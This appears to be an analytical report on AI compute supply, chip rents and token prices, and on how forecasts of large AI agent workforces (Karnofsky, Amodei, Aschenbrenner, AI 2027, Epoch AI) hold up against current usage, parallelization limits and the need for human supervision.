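Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how request length affects the number of tokens that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could write if they ran only Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025. For each batch of requests, the paper calculates how long the chips spend on arithmetic and how long they spend moving data, then uses the longer time. Epoch AI adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark runs with a similar model, which implied that chips achieve about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed.

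| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output per second, all chips | Agents writing 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 200 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 60 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5 million |

OpenRouter's average agentic request falls between the last two rows. These figures treat every request as new, so they understate what chips can do for agents that reuse cached text. But they may be too high because few of the benchmark runs used systems as large as those in the estimate. Applying the DeepSeek V4 Pro result of seven agents per chip to all 3.4 million chips gives 24 million agents, which is within the range. Both calculations assume that every chip runs agents, with none left for training, chatbots or search.

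### Rising rents and falling token prices

In 2026, renting chips became more expensive while buying tokens became cheaper. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written brief on Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch, and that customers renewing multi-year contracts for older Hopper chips, such as the H100, were paying twice the original price. It also reports that the cost of tokens fell by nearly 60 percent from May to November. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

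Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes from this divergence that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. The two prices alone can't establish that, because one is per hour and the other per token:

> chip cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

If rents rose 60 percent while token prices fell 60 percent, a chip would have to process four times as many tokens an hour to keep the same margin. Some of that increase occurred. Quilici and colleagues describe a software fix that raised output by 27 percent in one test by removing repeated setup work. Customers also moved to smaller models and sent more cached text, which both let a chip process more tokens. Nobody has published a figure for the whole market, so it is unclear whether these gains reached a factor of four.

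Rents are also hard to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for the H100, compared with $2.74 in transactions. For the B300, SemiAnalysis uses a retail rent of $4.25 an hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 in late November. Differences in date and contract type probably explain part of this gap. An estimate should use the rent for the type of contract the buyer would sign.

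### Whether companies sell tokens below cost

The number of AI workers that a given amount of money or computing capacity can support depends on whether a company owns its chips and how fast it serves its customers. The table shows the chip cost per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a B300 with agent traffic, assuming the chip is always busy.

| Output speed per user | Owned chip, $2.26 an hour | Retail rent, $4.25 | Late-November implied rent, $10.85 |
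|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.009 | $0.016 | $0.042 |
| 75 | $0.056 | $0.10 | $0.27 |
| 100 | $0.075 | $0.14 | $0.36 |
| 200 | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.68 |

At OpenRouter's average agentic price of $0.12, a company that owned its chips and served agents at 50 tokens per second would take in 14 times its chip costs. A company that rented chips at the November rate and served agents at 100 tokens per second would take in only a third of its chip costs. The comparison is rough because the $0.12 is an average across many models. It also leaves out idle time, which doubles the cost per token if a chip is busy only half the time.

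The hourly cost of owning a chip depends on how long it lasts and who buys it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight B300s at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.85 per chip-hour. That is a quarter more than the $2.26 SemiAnalysis gives for the largest buyers. For the older H100, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* assumes a life of only two years and gets $2.60 per hour, while SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists $1.17.

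In the H100 calculation, electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of the hourly cost. A company with idle chips can therefore charge far less than their full cost and still cover the extra expense of running them, though it would not earn enough to replace them. When chips are scarce, the relevant cost is what someone else would pay to rent them. A token price that covers both electricity and ownership can still bring in less than renting the chips out at the market rate.

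PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders cover the difference. This may be true of some sellers, but it does not fit Anthropic as a whole, which spent 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even with training included. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* guesses in a footnote that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 percent on its GPT models and that Kimi K2.6 sells for roughly what it costs to run.

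If the budget method uses a price below cost, investors are paying for part of the fleet. A simple test is to repeat the calculation with a rent-based cost. At $0.36 per million tokens, a million agents would cost $115 billion a year instead of $38 billion. The larger figure is safer for a plan that must still work after a price war ends.

### Why a million workers would not pay one worker's price

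Adding a million agents would affect the price of tokens, although adding one does not. If each ran nonstop at 36.5 million tokens an hour, together they would process about 6.1 quadrillion tokens a week, 25 times OpenRouter's volume in late November. In a quarter, they would process twice the 40 quadrillion tokens that Epoch AI cites as an estimate for all providers worldwide in early 2026.

A million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 4 percent of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 if they ran at 50 tokens per second, and 36 percent at 100. If all of those chips were already in use, other customers would have to give some up. If those customers' demand had a price elasticity of one, the price would rise about 4 percent at the slower speed and 56 percent at the faster one. Ten million of the faster agents would need 12 million chips, over three times as many as had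 been sold, so the existing stock couldn't supply them at any price.

Sellers say they are already short of chips. The venture investor Tunguz quotes three chief executives from mid-2026: Sundar Pichai called Alphabet "supply constrained", Andy Jassy expected Amazon to be short of capacity through 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang described cloud chips as "sold out". All three benefit when investors believe demand is strong, but the rise in rents supports their claims. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also cut customers' quotas at peak hours. When a company rations its service this way, customers can buy only up to their quota at the list price, so that price understates how scarce computing is.

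More money cannot quickly remove the shortage. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025, not the processors themselves. Memory also limits the number of open agent sessions, so a memory shortage affects agents more than short chats. Power is another constraint. The SemiAnalysis test systems use about 2 megawatts for just over a thousand chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a million agents would need about 0.3 gigawatts at 50 tokens per second and 2.4 gigawatts at 100.

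Supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips have better memory and better links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes both as important for inference and missing from the usual measure of arithmetic speed. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, though it called its evidence imperfect.

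New chips can make a capacity estimate out of date within months. In its own tests, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as many agent tokens per megawatt on its next system, Vera Rubin, as on the GB300, with both running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Current chips are very inefficient at that speed, so the gain at 50 tokens per second is likely to be much smaller.

A buyer who plans ahead can avoid some of the price increase by signing a long contract or buying chips, while one who needs a million agents next month must outbid existing customers. The budget method is therefore reliable only for fleets that are small compared with the market. For a larger fleet, an analyst should start with the number of chips that will exist on a given date, subtract those needed for other work, and then calculate what the rest would cost.

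## How forecasts of large AI workforces hold up

Since 2022, well-known forecasts of how many AI workers one company or the whole world could run have ranged from a few hundred thousand to nearly two billion. Most start from a stock of chips, as the capacity method does, and differ widely in the amount of computing per worker.

### Copies from a training run

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies afterward. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, put a number on this in 2022 on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*:

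> copies running for one year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The chips used to train it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

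Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run an AI still looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A busy agent on OpenRouter processes about 10,100 tokens a second, but if 90 percent of its input is cached, the chip computes only about 1,100 of them. That takes between 1.1 × 10^14 and 6.6 × 10^14 operations a second, so Karnofsky's figure is at most about seven times too low for such an agent. Chips also usually do less useful arithmetic when running a model than when training one, which would further reduce the number of copies they could run.

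The 10^30 operations are much further from current practice. The largest single training run in the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed below, uses 2 × 10^28 operations. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run about 6 million copies for a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects millions of AI workers. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, predicts that by about 2027 a company could use its training resources to run "millions of instances" of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats both the number and the speed. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people working the same hours.

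Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, considered it plausible that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, would arrive by 2027. He wrote that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each of which rises about threefold a year. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency increases about 100,000-fold in a decade, so the forecast requires a gain of that size in one year.

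Dividing the computing power used for training by the amount needed to run one copy gives the number of copies the same chips could run, but the company must still have those chips. If it rented them for training, it would have to pay to rent them again, though a company that had just built a human-level AI could probably raise the money.

### The copies in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a fictional company called OpenBrain whose models take over its research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates the size of the fleet:

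| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Pace of AI research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 times |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 times |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 times |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 times |

Dean treats the first quarter's speed as about 20 times that of human thought. At that speed, the 300,000 copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people, or as 25 million full-time workers if the copies run around the clock. Running them takes only 6 percent of OpenBrain's computing.

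The hardware assumptions have held up well so far. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow about 2.25-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dean also projected that OpenBrain would use about 10 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for that year.

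The assumptions about each copy are less secure. Dean assumes each copy stores an average of 20,000 tokens of conversation, but the average agentic request on OpenRouter has 86,200. In one of Dean's examples, a thousand specialized chips have enough memory for 440,000 copies, but they would have room for only 102,000 if conversations were as long as the OpenRouter average. On the other hand, the model forecast for early 2027 has 10 trillion active parameters per token, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion. A smaller model would leave room for many more copies.

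Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They have since published newer forecasts.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that AI could already handle. The 90 percent confidence interval was 400,000 to around 300 million.

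The calculation starts with how many tokens OpenAI could process in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which Epoch AI estimated could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's daily messages (about 4 billion) and sales to developers, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimated the tokens in a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million AI workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which would give only 2.4 to 24 million. The METR figures are the better guide because they measure the tokens a model uses to do the work.

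Other methods give much lower numbers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, 10^15 operations a second, yields about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts agents that work autonomously for 40 hours a week and estimates 6.8 million worldwide, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone.

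Epoch AI's next estimate, a year later, was far larger because it covered the whole world and chips not yet built. Li and Bye (2026) summarize the estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so Epoch AI used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers can make, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a result of 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

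Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 billion agents probably counts open sessions rather than agents working without a break. One B300 chip can hold about 48 open sessions but can run only about seven agents continuously. At seven per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 270 million chips, 80 times as many as all the GB200s and GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. At 48 per chip, they would need 40 million. If Epoch AI did count open sessions, those 40 million chips could run only about 280 million agents at OpenRouter's pace.

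| Forecast | AI workers | Date | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | about 300 million | around 2036 | 10^30 operations to train, 10^14 a second to run |
| Aschenbrenner | hundreds of millions | after AGI, plausibly 2027 | computing and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year |
| Amodei | millions | about 2027 | training chips run copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
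| Dean | 300,000 to 600,000 | 2027 | 6% of one company's computing, 230 to 430 tokens a second |
| Epoch AI, first estimate | 7 million | 2025 | 19 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI |
| Li and Bye | 33 to 171 million, or 1.9 billion on a cheap model | through 2027 | all the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 |

### OpenAI's digital workers with today's token counts

Epoch AI's first estimate is the easiest to recalculate because it gives a number of tokens per worker. A busy agent on OpenRouter uses 36.5 million tokens an hour, or 292 million in eight hours. The table divides the same 19 trillion daily tokens by different numbers of tokens per worker, with 90 percent of the agent's input cached.

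| Tokens counted for one worker | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low figure | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high figure | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Busy agent, output only | 2.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Busy agent, output and fresh input | 32 million | 600,000 |
| Busy agent, all tokens | 292 million | 65,000 |

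Counting only output tokens leaves the forecast almost unchanged, while counting every token cuts it by a factor of 100. Counting output and uncached input fits Epoch AI's hardware calculation best, because that calculation divides the chips' arithmetic by the arithmetic needed per token, and cached tokens need very little. This gives 600,000 workers, about a twelfth of the original median but still inside the confidence interval.

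If the average agentic conversation on OpenRouter, which lasts 16 minutes, completed an hour of human work, the number would rise to 2.2 million. If each job took four attempts, it would fall back to about 560,000.

The supply of computing has also grown. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measured the growth in the world's capacity to run agents. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, the 600,000 would have become about 2.7 million by the autumn of 2026. A year of new hardware would therefore make up for less than half of the twelvefold reduction.

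### Who has to pay for the workers

Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Dean all describe copies that an AI company runs on chips it already controls. A lower list price doesn't give the company more chips. It can indirectly affect how many copies the company runs, because customers' payments help finance the next data center. A software improvement that makes tokens cheaper to produce also lets the company run more copies.

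The forecast in *AI 2027* therefore still depends on revenue from customers. Dean expected the leading AI company to have $45 billion in revenue in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it will pass $45 billion for the year if its fourth quarter matches its third.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is also a count of the agents that chips could run, but most of those agents would have to work for paying customers. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for 19 to 38 percent of that fifth.

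Lower prices could close this gap without any more spending. If the price fell by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3, $1 trillion would buy the whole fifth. According to Epoch AI's newest measurement, which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, which is faster than the 5- to 10-fold rates discussed earlier, the price would fall far enough in four and a half to eight months. Each agent's work would then sell for much less, and the owners of the chips would earn $1 trillion instead of the larger sums. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough or the new chips will create a glut.

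A customer stops adding agents when the next one costs more than its work is worth. An AI company that runs agents on its own chips can't use those chips for other work at the same time, so it may stop adding agents long before it runs out of money.

Dean's 6 percent cap on the share of computing used to run copies is an example. More copies would produce more ideas but leave fewer chips to test them on, so OpenBrain uses 35 percent of its computing for experiments by the end of 2027. In the fourth quarter, it has the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Each of the 600,000 copies takes about 1.5 of them to run and has almost 9 for experiments. If OpenBrain doubled the number of copies by taking chips from experiments, each copy would have fewer than 4 for experiments.

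### What present use looks like

The fleets of agents in use today are far smaller than those in most of these forecasts. All the agentic traffic on OpenRouter in late November was equivalent to about 32,000 agents working nonstop. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes search, a thirtieth of the fleet that *AI 2027* forecasts for early 2027.

In everyday research at AI companies, agents probably do the work of no more than a few tens of thousands of people. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total. In August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a researcher worked. If everyone at the leading laboratories used agents that heavily, the agents would work as many hours as about 31,000 full-time employees.

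People may also be directing much of this work. API keys labeled agentic accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21 percent of its requests, and the label doesn't show how closely anyone was supervising the work.

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) looked for autonomous work in weekly token use. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would have about a seventh (14.3 percent) of the week's tokens. Among the businesses in Ramp's data, Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

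A reader commenting on Kharazian's post offers another explanation for the weekly pattern. Customers send most of their orders and support requests on weekdays, so an agent would use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday even if it handled every order and request alone.

The fall in Sunday's share over the year is even harder to interpret than its low level. Suppose some tokens came from agents that ran evenly all week and the rest followed the pattern of card transactions. Sunday's 9.8 percent would then mean that about 42 percent of tokens came from round-the-clock agents in late 2025, and 6.3 percent would mean that none did by the following summer. Businesses are unlikely to have shut down all such agents while their token use was growing so fast. More plausibly, the early heavy users included many programmers who worked on weekends, and office workers with regular hours joined them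 later. That could lower Sunday's share even if the number of autonomous agents was rising.

Another reader cites AT&T, which reportedly uses nearly 500 agentic workflows. Each began under human oversight and gets more autonomy only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. If most companies do the same, they may add supervised agents faster than they release old ones from supervision.

Session records could settle the question, but as the first reader suggests, they would have to show who or what started each run and who acted on the result. Records from customer support would be especially useful, because a company could compare the hours when agents closed tickets with its staff's working hours. Jobs with a long backlog, such as converting old software to a new language, would provide another test. They don't depend on weekday orders, so agents that needed no supervision could work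 on them all weekend. If token use on those jobs also dropped on Sundays, Kharazian's reading would be much more convincing.

### Whether more copies mean more output

Even a fully autonomous fleet may produce much less than its size suggests. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced one algorithm. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that whichever of two quantities is smaller limits research:

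> effective research input = the smaller of the researchers and chips available, and the amount that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine

If current methods could make good use of 50,000 agents on a project, the next 950,000 would add nothing until the methods improved.

Duplication can waste a lot of work. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. With 1,000 agents, about 632 of the ideas get at least one agent. With 10,000 agents, nearly all 1,000 do, so ten times the workforce tests only 58 percent more ideas. A coordinator could cover all of them with 1,000 agents by assigning each a different idea. Copies of one model may do worse than random choice because they tend to pick the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

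Real teams have already run into such problems at a small scale, including Anthropic's compiler agents and an early version of Cursor's system.

Coordinating agents better doesn't eliminate the time experiments take. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten any of them. If a project needs four month-long rounds of experiments, one after another, it will take four months however many agents it has. Faster chips or better methods would shorten the rounds.

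Trammell also gives reasons for optimism about AI researchers. New copies can start with everything the others have learned, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain from this, followed by a new limit. It might rise fast enough that it never matters, but economists have barely studied how fast it rises. To measure this rate, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

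*AI 2027* has the number of copies double between the first and last quarters of 2027 and each copy become 1.9 times as fast, but the pace of research rises 500-fold, so nearly all of that increase has to come from better models. Showing that OpenBrain could run only 100,000 copies would therefore weaken the scenario less than showing that the models would not improve so quickly. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends more on the number of copies, because it uses hundreds of millions to get the tenfold acceleration that Dean's fleet reaches with 400,000. The gap is smaller if Aschenbrenner is counting workers at human speed, since Dean's 400,000 fast copies would be equivalent to about 42 million full-time people.

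Large AI workforces also need people to check their work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test in which none of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organization's standard for employees on tasks from its own work. In August, OpenAI's researchers supervised 3.1 days of agent work per human day. If people could supervise no more than that, the low end of Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 would require about 45 million supervisors and the high end about 226 million, more than twice the number of knowledge workers in the United States. A person can oversee far more agents when a computer can check the results, as with a formal proof, so workforces of this size are likely to appear first in that kind of work.
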